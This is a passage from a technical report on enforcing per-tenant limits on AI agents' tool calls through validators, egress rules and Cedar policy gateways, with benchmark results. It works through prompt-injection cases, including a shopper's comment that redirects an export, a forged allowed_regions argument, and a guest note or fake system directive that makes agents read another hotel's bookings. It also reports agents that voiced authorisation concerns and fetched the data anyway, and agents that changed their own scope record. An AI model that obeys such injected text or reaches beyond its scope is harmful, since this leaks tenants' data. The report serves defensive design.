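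In Anthropic's domain lists, an entry for a specific subdomain such as `docs.example.com` does not cover the parent domain or its other subdomains. An entry such as `*.example.com` is invalid and causes the request to fail with an error.

The rule for paths is easier to get wrong. An entry with a path never matches an address in web fetch. On an allowlist, `example.com/blog` permits nothing and somebody will soon complain, but on a blocklist it blocks nothing and probably nobody will notice. The older version of the web fetch page listed paths as supported, so a blocklist written then may now block less than its author intended.

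Neither provider documents a way to permit a bare domain without its subdomains. If the operator copies `alder.example` from Alder's record into either filter, the filter also admits `archive.alder.example`. The operator can't fix this at Anthropic by also blocking the archive, because the API rejects a request with both an allowlist and a blocklist. LibreChat, an open-source chat application, treats bare domains differently. In the example in its *MCP settings*, `example.com` matches only that domain, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains, and an entry may include a scheme and port. A policy record that feeds several systems should therefore state whether each entry includes subdomains, and the operator needs to make small changes to the entries for each system. Administrators can also set domain lists for a whole organisation, and a later part of this report covers how these combine with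 a request's own list.

A search filter restricts which sites results come from, but the search provider still receives the model's full query, which could include a customer's name.

There is weak evidence that enforcement sometimes fails. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains got through at a rate of 13 in 213. Replies suggested a mismatch in how the system normalises host names, or filtering after retrieval, but nobody established the cause. An operator can check for blocked domains because OpenAI's tool can return every address it consulted, including those the answer doesn't cite.

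### What a region code covers

Region codes are short fixed strings, so an exact comparison is enough. Implementing "EU only" as a test for the prefix `eu-` would also permit `eu-west-2` and `eu-central-2`, AWS's regions in London and Zurich, which are outside the European Union. Codes also differ between clouds (`eu-west-1` is AWS's region in Ireland, and `europe-west1` is Google's in Belgium), so a service that uses both should store the provider with the code.

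When a region matches the list, the operator knows where the tool will write its first copy, but later copies can go elsewhere. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, can replicate a whole storage area to another region, and Microsoft's geo-redundant storage does this by design. CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, has no single region and may cache a file in many countries.

AWS's own control, the `aws:RequestedRegion` condition, has the same limit. It restricts which regional endpoint can receive a call but not the call's effects, so a permitted request to `eu-central-1` could set up replication to Virginia. For a few global services, such as IAM, the condition's value is `us-east-1` wherever the caller is, so a rule that allows only European regions blocks them unless the administrator adds an exception.

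Data also goes to the model. When an Alder user asks for a summary, the application sends the report's text to a model, which can happen without any call to `export_report`. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, offers cross-region inference, which uses spare capacity in other regions. With a European profile, a request sent from Frankfurt may be processed in Paris or Stockholm, and a global profile can use regions around the world. Microsoft sells similar global and European options for the models it hosts. Stored data stays where the customer put it, but prompts and answers may be sent to other regions.

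Paris and Stockholm are in the European Union, so this might satisfy a tenant whose contract says "EU only". Alder's contract names two regions, and a European profile goes beyond them. The validator can't catch this, because no tool argument contains the model's location. The application has to choose each tenant's model endpoint before the run starts, so it needs to know whether Alder's limit covers storage, processing or both. The single `regions` field in the policy context doesn't specify this, but separate fields for storage and processing would.

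The delivery address raises the same problem. `https://alder.example/inbox` passes the domain test, but its server may be in Virginia. The operator can't reliably tell a server's location from its domain name. If the contract requires the delivered copy to stay in Europe, Alder has to confirm where its server is when it registers the address.

### SQL and other free text

Google's database tool, described in the first section, relies on a function named `explainQuery` to extract the table names from a query so they can be compared with the list of permitted tables. Google marks this function as hypothetical and the enforcement code as a placeholder, so the developer has to do the difficult work of writing both.

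Extracting the tables from a query takes a SQL parser or, better, the database's own query planner, because searching for the word after `FROM` misses joins and subqueries. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and its name does not reveal which tables it reads. Two schemas (named groups of tables) can each have a table `sales`, so the check should convert every name to its full form, such as `reporting.sales`, before comparing.

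The test can miss some queries even when extraction is correct. A query that only calls a function may touch no table that the planner reports. The tool then compares an empty set with the list, and the query passes because an empty set is a subset of every list. In some databases, such a function can read files or change data.

Google's example also has a `select_only` setting, which accepts a query only if it starts with `SELECT`. This check refuses harmless queries that begin with `WITH`, a common way to name an intermediate result. It also accepts `SELECT ... INTO`, which creates a new table in PostgreSQL and SQL Server, and a second statement after a semicolon if the database driver allows one.

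The same example appears in four programming languages, and the versions behave differently. The Java version negates the policy setting, so it restricts queries only when that setting is not enabled. The Go version skips the table check when the policy's list of tables is missing or has an unexpected type. These errors matter even in sketches, because developers copy example code.

A list of tables also can't separate tenants who share them. If Alder's and Birch's orders are in one table, the list permits a query on that table, and the query can return both tenants' orders. The database therefore needs its own limits, such as a read-only account and rules that filter rows. Where possible, the developer should replace the free text with narrow arguments. For example, a tool `sales_total(month, product)` runs a fixed query, and the validator can check both values exactly. Google similarly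 recommends building tools that expose only the actions the developer wants.

### Where argument checks stop and egress rules start

An argument check works only if the arguments determine what the tool will do. For a tool that runs shell commands or Python code, they often don't. A program can assemble an address from pieces while it runs, so the text the validator receives may contain no domain, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

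For such tools, the operator needs to restrict network access itself. An egress rule lists the destinations a machine may connect to, and a firewall or proxy outside the process enforces it. The rule also covers redirects, later name lookups and validator mistakes, because all of these end in a connection.

The operator should find out which traffic goes through the firewall. In Anthropic's Chat and Cowork, an organisation's list of allowed network hosts applies to web fetch and shell commands but not to web search or connectors. Anthropic's *Web tools* explains that in the version of Claude Desktop that runs on other companies' model services, fetch follows the egress allowlist but search runs on the model provider's servers. The customer's firewall therefore can't filter the sites that the search visits.

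In a service with many tenants, egress rules also can't distinguish one tenant's connections from another's, because they all come from the export service. The firewall's list must therefore include every destination that any tenant may use, and because Birch may use any destination, the list permits everything. A shared rule can still block private and metadata addresses for all tenants. To enforce Alder's domain at the network level, the operator would have to run Alder's exports in a separate worker with its own list, or use a proxy that receives the tenant's identity from the application. The extra infrastructure is worthwhile for tools that run code, but probably unnecessary for `export_report`, because the validator can check its arguments.

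Data can leak through a permitted destination. In *10th September 2025*, a note on Claude's web fetch tool, Willison (2025) considers the tool's domain allowlist a strong protection only if none of the listed domains can be used to send data out. A file-sharing site fails that condition, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't distinguish Alder's account there from a stranger's.

Willison also credits another rule in the same tool, which allows it to fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This rule stops an attack that tells the model to write private data into a web address, because the resulting address is new. It would not protect `export_report`, which sends the report in the body of the request. The attacker can use the address in the shopper's comment unchanged, and that address has already appeared in the conversation.

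## Checking tool calls at a gateway with a policy engine

The nightly job skips `check_export`, and a second agent that another team builds in a different framework needs its own copy of the check. An auditor who wants to know which customers can send data to the United States has to read every agent's code.

A gateway checks all tool calls in one place. Agents send their calls to it, and it forwards those that the operator's rules permit. The gateway usually relies on a policy engine, software that evaluates each request against written rules and returns allow or deny. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks in application code are sturdier than prompts but become hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools and services.

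Agents and gateways often communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling the tools on a server. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating a policy before a call runs. A gateway can add this step with little change to the agent or the tool server, because it acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the tool server.

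### One request through AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's set of services for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), its policy feature became generally available in March 2026 in thirteen regions. These include Ireland and Frankfurt, the two in Alder's contract. The operator writes rules in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language that AWS developed, and attaches them to a gateway.

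Suppose the Alder user asks for the September report and the model again guesses `us-east-1`. The gateway receives the tool call together with the user's access token, which the login service has signed. The token contains claims, which are short statements about the user such as an ID or a tenant name. Once the gateway has verified the token, it builds a Cedar request from the two:

| Part of the Cedar request | Value for this call | Where it comes from |
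|---|---|---|
| principal (who is asking) | `OAuthUser::"user-17"` | the token's `sub` claim |
| tags on the principal | `tenant = "alder"` | the token's claims |
| action | `ExportTool___export_report` | the name of the tool |
| resource | this gateway | the gateway's own identifier |
| `context.input` | `r-2209`, `us-east-1`, `https://alder.example/inbox` | the arguments that the model wrote |

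AWS's *Policy Overview* shows the same mapping for a refund tool, with a rule that lets one named user issue refunds of less than $500. The tags and the arguments arrive by different routes, so injected text can change the arguments in `context.input` but not the tags.

Cedar rules either permit or forbid requests. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. It denies all other requests, including those that match no rule. The order of the rules makes no difference, so nobody can open a gap by putting a rule in the wrong place.

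### A Cedar rule for Alder's regions

This rule lets Alder's users export to their two regions:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ExportTool___export_report",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway_arn>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("tenant") &&
  principal.getTag("tenant") == "alder" &&
  ["eu-west-1", "eu-central-1"].contains(context.input.region)
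};
```

The first part restricts the rule to one tool on one gateway. The conditions check that the token has a `tenant` claim, that its value is `alder`, and that the region is in the list. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses the same `contains` test to limit a shipping tool to three countries. The call with `us-east-1` fails the last condition and no other rule permits it, so the gateway refuses it without contacting the tool.

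Birch gets its own permit rule without the line about regions. Cobalt has no rule, so its exports are denied by default. This works only as long as nobody adds a broader permit, because one matching permit is enough to allow a call.

Alder's domain is harder because Cedar has no regular expressions and no function for parsing a web address. It has only `like`, which compares text with a pattern in which `*` stands for anything. A suitable condition is

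```
context.input.destination_url like "https://alder.example/*"
```

Because the pattern includes the slash after the domain, it fixes the address up to the end of the host, so any correct parser will read the host as `alder.example`. Without the slash, the pattern would repeat the prefix mistake in Claude Code and LangChain. The condition also rejects some harmless spellings, such as `https://ALDER.example/inbox`.

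#### How many rules

The limits in this design are part of the rule text, so every tenant with its own limits needs its own rule. Tenants with identical limits can share a rule. AWS allows 1,000 rules per policy engine. If the login service adds a claim such as `export_zone = "eu"`, a single rule can map that value to the two regions for every tenant that has the claim. Alder's domain belongs only to Alder, so it still needs a separate rule or a lookup.

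The nightly job may not have a tenant claim, because a gateway can authenticate callers through IAM, AWS's own identity system, instead of user tokens. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these callers have no tags, only an identifier containing their account and role. To restrict the job by tenant, the operator would have to give it a separate role for each tenant and write rules that match the role names.

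#### What AWS checks in the rules themselves

The gateway generates a schema from the tools and their parameters, and AWS validates each rule against it when someone creates the rule. A rule that misspells a parameter, such as `context.input.regoin`, therefore fails at creation rather than at run time.

AWS also checks rules for mistakes by translating them into mathematical formulas. If somebody writes Alder's condition as `region == "eu-west-1" && region == "eu-central-1"`, using "and" instead of "or" by mistake, the analysis detects that the rule permits nothing, because no region can equal both. It also detects rules that permit everything and permit rules that a forbid rule cancels out. It can also compare an old set of rules with a new one. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The change looks stricter but narrows the exception, so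 the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused.

The analysis has no copy of Alder's contract, however. If somebody adds `eu-west-2`, which is London, the rule is valid and consistent, and wrong.

The gateway also applies the rules when an agent requests the list of tools, leaving out any tool that the rules would deny regardless of the arguments. Cobalt's agent doesn't receive `export_report`, but Alder's does because some of its calls to that tool could succeed.

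### Looking up what the token does not contain

Cedar decides from the request alone and can't query a database. For limits that are in neither the token nor the rules, AWS provides interceptors. An interceptor is a function, supplied by the operator and hosted on Lambda, AWS's service for short pieces of code, that the gateway runs before or after each tool call.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an article by three AWS employees, shows the two parts together. An insurance company's agent has five tools for querying insurance records. The company wants users in the EU to receive summaries but not individual records, and it keeps each user's location in a database. A call goes through these steps:

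1. The gateway verifies the user's token and passes the request to the interceptor.
2. The interceptor reads the user's identity from the token and looks up the location. (The sample uses a small table inside the function, where a production system would query the database.)
3. The interceptor adds the result to the tool's arguments as `geography` and returns the changed request.
4. Cedar evaluates the changed request. A forbid rule matches if `geography` is "EU" and the tool is one of the two that return individual records.
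5. If Cedar allows the call, the gateway sends the changed request to the tool.

Cedar can't run first because it would have no location to test. With these rules, a policyholder in the United States can query individual records, while one in the EU gets an HTTP 403 (Forbidden) error.

The example permits every tool for every user by default and then forbids particular cases, so any case the forbid rules omit is allowed. The EU rule doesn't cover `text_to_sql`, the tool for free-form database questions, although a second rule, for users in a "restricted" location, does. If `text_to_sql` runs the queries it writes, an EU user may be able to get individual records through it unless another control blocks this. A user with no recorded location gets the value "UNKNOWN", which neither rule forbids.

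#### Why it takes two parts

| | Cedar rule | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Query a database or another service | no | yes |
| Change the arguments | no | yes |
| Refuse a call | yes | yes, by answering in place of the tool |
| Record each decision | automatic once the operator turns on log delivery | only what its code logs |
| Change a rule | an API call | new code and a redeployment |
| Added time | under 1 millisecond | the function's start-up and running time |

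An interceptor could check tool calls without Cedar. AWS's *Types of interceptors* explains that if the interceptor function returns a response instead of only a changed request, the gateway sends that response straight back to the agent. The insurance sample uses this to refuse tools that a user's group may not call. Cedar adds a uniform log and rules that are quick to change and that an auditor can read. The AWS employees recommend letting the interceptor fetch facts and Cedar make the decision.

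By default, AWS leaves request headers out of the interceptor's input. The user's token travels in a header, so the interceptor has no verified identity to look up unless the operator turns on `passRequestHeaders`. The interceptor then receives live credentials, so its logs must not include the headers.

### Trusted and model-written values in one record

From the request, a Cedar rule can read only the principal's tags and `context.input`. The interceptor therefore has to put the location among the tool's arguments, next to values that the model wrote, and the record doesn't mark which values came from the interceptor.

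Consider the same pattern for Alder. The interceptor reads the policy record and adds the permitted regions, and one rule can then serve every tenant with a list:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ExportTool___export_report",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway_arn>"
)
when {
  context.input has allowed_regions &&
  context.input.allowed_regions.contains(context.input.region)
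};
```

This is the fourth argument, `allowed_regions`, that was unsafe when the model filled it in. It is safe here only if the interceptor replaces whatever the model wrote. The difference can be one line of Python:

```python
# Safe: replaces any value from the model
args["allowed_regions"] = sorted(policy.regions)

# Unsafe: keeps the model's value if there is one
args.setdefault("allowed_regions", sorted(policy.regions))
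```

Suppose the shopper's comment asks for an export to `us-east-1` with `allowed_regions` set to `["us-east-1"]`. With the first line, Cedar compares `us-east-1` with Alder's two regions and denies the call. With the second, it compares two values supplied by the attacker and allows the call. An ordinary test would not reveal the mistake, because a model that behaves normally leaves `allowed_regions` empty and the interceptor fills it correctly.

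The model may well know that the `allowed_regions` field exists. AWS derives the schema for `context.input` from the tool's declared parameters, so the tool presumably has to declare the field, and the gateway then includes it in the tool list. A second interceptor, which runs on responses, can remove it from the list. This tidies the list but doesn't protect anything, because an attacker can guess the name.

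The interceptor also has to write every trusted field on every call. If it marks Birch with `unrestricted: true` and adds nothing for other tenants, an injected call from Alder that includes `unrestricted: true` would pass. The interceptor therefore has to write `unrestricted: false` on Alder's calls.

AWS's sample overwrites `geography` correctly, but only when the call contains an `arguments` object. MCP allows a client to omit that object, and every parameter of the sample's `query_claims` function is optional. A call without arguments would reach Cedar with no location, and the forbid rule would not match. The sample's tool would probably still fail, because the sample supplies the tenant's database credentials under the same condition. A developer who copies only the location check would not have that accidental protection. The fix is to create the `arguments` object when it is missing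 and, as in the rule above, to permit the call only if the trusted field is present.

The interceptor also puts those database credentials in the arguments, and the policy engine's log records the full authorisation context for each decision. Anyone who adopts the pattern should check whether working credentials end up in the logs.

Where a limit fits into the token, a tag avoids all of this, because claims never enter `context.input`.

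### ToolHive and Microsoft's toolkit

ToolHive, software from the company Stacklok for running MCP servers, also uses Cedar but gives it more to work with. According to Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*, every claim in the token becomes an attribute with the prefix `claim_`, and every simple argument becomes one with the prefix `arg_`. A claim that holds a list of strings becomes a Cedar set. If the login service puts the permitted regions into the token, one rule covers every tenant that has a list, with no interceptor:

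```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"call_tool",
  resource == Tool::"export_report"
)
when {
  principal has claim_regions &&
  principal.claim_regions.contains(resource.arg_region)
};
```

ToolHive also merges claims and arguments into one context record, but it keeps them apart by prefixing claims with `claim_` and arguments with `arg_`. If the model invents an argument called `claim_regions`, it appears as `arg_claim_regions` and the rule ignores it, so the operator doesn't have to overwrite anything.

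ToolHive can't represent an argument that is an object or a list, so a Cedar rule can check only that the argument was present. If a developer combined `region` and `destination_url` into a single `destination` object, no Cedar rule could test either value. Keeping them as separate strings, as `export_report` does, is therefore a better design for a gateway. ToolHive can also let an external service make the decision. That service could do its own lookups, but it receives the arguments only if the operator turns on `include_args`.

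Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, is an open-source layer between an agent and its tool servers. It accepts rules in YAML (a plain configuration format), Rego (the language of the OPA policy engine) or Cedar. Rules can allow a call, deny it or require a person's approval. The toolkit can check ordinary function calls as well as MCP traffic, and Microsoft provides adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks, including LangChain and the OpenAI and Google kits. Microsoft describes cryptographic identities for agents but not for the customers they act for. In the export service, one agent serves both Alder and Birch, so the operator would still have to supply the tenant's attributes.

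To show why such a layer is needed, Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against agents that had only safety instructions in their prompts. The violation rate was 26.67%, which matches 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts. This is more evidence against relying on the system prompt, but the test didn't measure how well the toolkit works.

### What a gateway gains and costs

The main benefit is that the rules and the record of decisions are in one place. An operator can answer the auditor's question about the United States by searching the rules, and the log records each refusal, whichever agent caused it. A security team can change a rule without changing the agents. In an emergency, a rule that forbids everything takes effect immediately and overrides every permit. AWS's `LOG_ONLY` mode records decisions without enforcing them, so an operator can test Alder's new rule on a week of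 real traffic before it blocks anyone.

AWS and Microsoft both report that evaluating the rules takes under a millisecond per call, which is negligible beside a model's response time. An interceptor takes longer, especially when Lambda has to start the function from scratch, and a database lookup adds more time.

A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If the tool server also accepts connections from elsewhere, the nightly job can bypass the gateway just as it bypassed the validator, so the operator has to configure the server to accept calls only from the gateway. Calls to tools that run inside the agent's own process, such as a Python function or a shell, never reach an external gateway.

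Calls that go through a gateway can also bypass its rules. ToolHive's composite tools run several steps on different servers. ToolHive authorises the composite tool once and not each step, so the tool can use a server that a rule forbids. Until version 0.51.0, ToolHive also let two kinds of MCP request skip authorisation.

Rule languages limit what the gateway can test. AWS's documentation lists no support for comparing dates and times, and its schema gives rules no access to the current time. However, an AWS blog post shows a rule that uses the current time to refuse refunds on orders older than 90 days. Operators should test a rule like that before relying on it.

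A gateway also checks each call separately. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit did not detect when a series of permitted calls together did something harmful. For example, ten small exports would each pass even if together they copied a whole customer database.

A Cedar decision is only allow or deny, so it doesn't include the regions that would work, as the validator's response does. This is a good reason to keep `check_export` for corrections and have the gateway enforce the limit after it. Both then need the same policy data, or their decisions will conflict.

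### Measured results

None of these products has a published test of how well argument rules stop attacks, so the best measurements come from research systems with a similar design. Most of those systems derive the limits from the user's task, not from a tenant's contract.

#### Limits from the user's request

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that keep the expected tool but change one argument, as the shopper's comment does. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. Each sensitive argument in an action has a binding, which requires the argument either to equal a value in the request or to come from the output of a particular tool. Ordinary code then checks every call against these bindings and a cap on the number of uses. If the agent needs an action that isn't on the list, another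 model reviews it, so the system is not fully deterministic.

The defence was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which some of the material contains injected instructions. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to zero. The agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without the defence. Average time per task rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because of the extra model calls.

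On a second benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, removing only the argument bindings raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%, so checking which tool the agent calls was not enough. The share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed (44.3% with the bindings, 45.0% without). The defence was weaker against attacks that spread their instructions over many records, where it reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max.

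Limits based on the task and limits based on the tenant prevent different failures. The shopper's comment would get past Birch's tenant record, but ToolFence would probably stop it, because the address in the comment came from neither the user's request nor an approved source. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request identifies the attacker's account as a "new landlord's" account, and ToolFence accepted the payment. An allowlist like Alder's would refuse any unapproved recipient, whatever the user typed. A service with customers like Alder and Birch has reason to use both kinds of limit.

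*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived signed token for each approved call. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to make the agent write a particular text, which no tool check can prevent. The rest used arguments that the policy had not restricted, as in the `notify_email` problem, or values from fields that it had not marked as untrusted. Rules built for one set of tasks can also be far too strict for another. When *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied rules from AgentDojo to a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7% without any defence.

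#### Limits from the owner of the data

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to the export service, a proxy between agents and their tools that evaluates Cedar rules. The data owner's rules set the most that any agent may do, and a second set of rules for each agent can only narrow this. The proxy takes the agent's identity from the platform and never from the arguments, which avoids the overwriting problem. It also goes further than a check on arguments, since it can narrow a query before sending it and remove records or fields from the answer.

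They ran 3,621 trials with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used business systems. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Agents with detailed rules in their prompts failed in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% for the same agents behind the proxy. The reduction shrinks to 41.2 percentage points when each group of related scenarios has equal weight. Forbidden changes, the outcome most like an Alder export to `us-east-1`, fell from 5.5% of trials to none.

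Agents behind the proxy did what the user had asked in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%. This drop overstates the effect on normal use, because the policy was meant to refuse ten of the 71 tasks outright and hold two more for an outside decision. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged. Agents completed 90.0% of the trials of those tasks, but five tasks are too few to show how often the proxy would hinder ordinary work.

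Two weaknesses matter for a service with many tenants. The simulated systems included no cross-tenant tests, so nobody measured whether one customer's agent could reach another's data. Permitted arguments can also leak information. In one trial, the proxy hid an email field from the agent but still let it filter on that field. The agent tried one search term after another and worked out part of the hidden value from the number of matching rows, without breaking any rule.

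## Taking the tenant out of the tool's arguments

Letting the model choose between Alder's two regions does little harm, because Alder has approved both. Many services also make the tenant an argument, such as `tenant_id`, on every tool. They check that the caller may act for that tenant, then return its rows. Baig and colleagues tested what happens when a language model fills in this argument. They used the booking system of Fandaqah, a Saudi company that serves hotels from one shared database.

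Each hotel is a tenant. A receptionist works for one hotel, while a regional manager may be responsible for several. A caller's entitlement is the set of hotels the caller may access. In the conventional design, the tool is `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, and the server returns the hotel's reservations if the entitlement includes that hotel.

Suppose a manager's entitlement covers three hotels, the Harbour, the Mill and the Station. She asks the agent to summarise tomorrow's arrivals at the Harbour, but a guest has written in a booking's notes field that the assistant should also fetch the Mill's reservations. If the model follows the note, it calls `get_reservations` with the Mill's ID, and the server returns the rows because the Mill is in the manager's entitlement. The check worked correctly, but it let a guest choose which hotel's data the agent read.

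Write E(p) for the entitlement of caller *p*, and Rows(t) for the rows of tenant *t*. One successful injection can then reach

```
Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over every tenant t in E(p)
```

For the manager this is 25,000 reservations, although her task needed only the Harbour's. For the receptionist it is one hotel, so the argument adds no risk. The most exposed accounts are those with the widest entitlements, such as the accounts of regional managers, outside accountants and the operator's own support staff, who may be able to reach the entire database.

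The manager is already allowed to read all three hotels' bookings, so the extra read does the most harm when the agent can also send data out, or when its answer goes to someone else, such as a colleague who works only at the Harbour.

A tenant argument would also weaken the checks on `export_report`. Suppose an accountant works for both Alder and Birch, and the tool has a fourth argument, `tenant_id`, that the application uses to load the policy record. The shopper could then write a comment telling the agent to export the report with `tenant_id` set to `birch`. The validator would read Birch's record, find no restrictions and permit `collector.example`. Unless other code checks who owns `r-2209`, the tool would send Alder's report there.

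### An interface without a tenant

The fix in the hotel system is to remove the `hotel_id` argument, so the tool becomes `get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)`. The server reads the scope (the tenants whose rows a call may touch) from the user's signed login token, and code below the tool filters every query by that scope. If the model follows the guest's note, it has no argument for the Mill's ID, and the server rejects any call that includes a `hotel_id` anyway.

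Removing the argument does not by itself shrink Reachable(p). If the manager's token lists three hotels, the new tool may return bookings from all three without any injection. Baig and colleagues' formal goal requires every returned row to belong to a tenant in the entitlement. This allows the same set as Reachable(p), and a correct check on `hotel_id` also meets the goal. They acknowledge that the goal does not confine a session to the hotel the user intended. To do that, the application has to narrow the scope to one hotel before the run starts, as they did in their experiment.

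For callers with several tenants, they propose a first tool that lists only the caller's own hotels. The server then checks the selection against the entitlement, so the selection can never widen the caller's access. But the model makes the selection, and the guest's note could still lead it to switch from the Harbour to the Mill. It is safer for the user to choose the hotel from a menu in the application, outside the conversation. The application stores the choice in the policy context, where every tool reads it. Changing hotels should also start a new conversation, because otherwise the Harbour's guest notes would still be in the context window when the agent gained access to the Mill's data.

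A manager who needs to compare hotels can have a separate tool for it. For example, `compare_occupancy(month)` could return one total for each hotel in her entitlement, without giving the model any individual bookings.

Some published tools work similarly. Google's *AuthServices* describes "authenticated parameters" in the company's server for connecting agents to databases. The server replaces each one's value with a field from the caller's login token. In an example from Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, the user ID and the tenant ID both come from the token. A developer can therefore keep an existing query with a tenant parameter and change only where the parameter's value comes from.

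Supabase, which hosts databases, lets a developer restrict its MCP server to one project by adding the project's ID to the server's address. The server then stops offering the tools that list projects and organisations, and a matching option in the client library leaves `project_id` out of the tool schemas. Without the restriction, the agent can reach every project in the organisation. The restriction is part of the client's configuration, not the user's credential, so anyone who can edit that configuration can change or remove it.

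### An experiment with three versions of the tool

To measure the difference, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials in which an agent received a hotel task and a server with read access to the bookings. The user was entitled to three hotels and was working in one. They compared three versions of the interface:

- a tool with a `hotel_id` argument, which the server checked against the entitlement;
- a tool without the argument, whose scope came from the session;
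- the first tool again, with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any request to do so.

Some trials were ordinary tasks used as a control. In others, the user asked for the same figures for another hotel and gave a plausible reason, that they were preparing a comparison. The rest contained an injection, either a fake system directive in the user's message or an instruction hidden in a guest note that the tool returned.

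A trial counted as a leak if any tool result contained a row from a hotel other than the one the user was working in. The researchers checked this in the server's log and ignored the agent's account of what it had done. They also recorded whether the agent tried to read another hotel's data, to distinguish trials in which the agent made no attempt from those in which the tool blocked one.

The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, three tiers of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two small open models. Some agents called the tools from a command line and others through MCP. Before pooling the results, the researchers ran the same 27 cases through both routes, and the servers' decisions matched every time.

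These are the results for the plausible request:

| | `hotel_id`, checked | No `hotel_id` | `hotel_id` and a prompt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 56 | 33 |
| Agents that tried to read another hotel | 26 | 24 observed | 0 |
| Reads that the tool served | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The 24 is an undercount because a well-formed call through MCP can't name a hotel, so the MCP runs contain no attempts for the log to record.

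The 26 out of 26 result follows from the design, because the user was entitled to the other hotels and a correct check had to accept every call. The server also served all 46 reads that the two kinds of injection produced. The experiment adds an estimate of how often agents attempt such reads, and attempts were common even without an attack. Several agents raised a concern about authorisation and then included the other hotel's figures anyway.

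The plausible request is arguably not an attack, because an entitled user asked for the data. Baig and colleagues chose it for that reason. A detector that looks for malicious text would find nothing in an ordinary business request, so only the session's scope can settle whether the comparison is allowed. These 26 reads were therefore failures only if the operator meant the session to cover one hotel. The 46 reads that followed an injection are clearer failures.

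Twelve of the 56 agents whose tools had no `hotel_id` argument still obtained another hotel's rows, because the test kept each agent's scope in a record that the agent could change. A signed token would prevent the agent from changing its scope.

#### Differences between models

With the checked `hotel_id` argument, the models behaved very differently. The table gives the number of trials that leaked.

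| Model | Plausible request | Imitation system directive | Hidden guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Resistance to one kind of request did not predict resistance to another. Claude Opus 5 refused both injections every time and complied with the plausible request every time. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every imitation directive but ignored every hidden note. The newer GPT-5.6 models refused everything, so a model upgrade could change behaviour greatly without any code edits. Moving to a cheaper model or another provider could instead make the agent comply more often.

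Some of these cells contain very few trials. The two open models together had only two trials of each kind of request, and three trials give little evidence of how often Gemini would comply with a plausible request.

### How well a rule in the prompt works

The version with a prompt rule also leaked nothing in 33 trials, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its leak rate is 10%. Fifteen of the trials used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused the same request without any rule, so those trials can't show whether the rule helped. The other 18 used Claude Opus 5, which leaked 18 times out of 18 without the rule and never with it. That is a large effect, but with 18 trials the upper bound rises to about 18%. Baig and colleagues never tried the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that had obeyed the injections.

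Longer policies give worse results. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a simulated customer service benchmark, where an agent serves airline passengers or shoppers under a written company policy. One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy bookings. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the airline agent's calls that changed data broke the policy, as did 30.8% of the retail agent's. With a check outside the model, the shares were 2.6% and 6.9%, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as without it.

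These trials contained no attacks, so the violations were ordinary mistakes. The airline figure falls to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of a clause about asking the customer for confirmation. The agent ran on an open model with 26 billion parameters. A second open model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse on the airline tasks, at 86.9% without the check and 7.1% with it. Frontier models would probably break the policy less often, but the experiment did not include any.

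Yu and colleagues had a language model translate the written policy into the rules for the check, which can introduce errors. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user had authenticated. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

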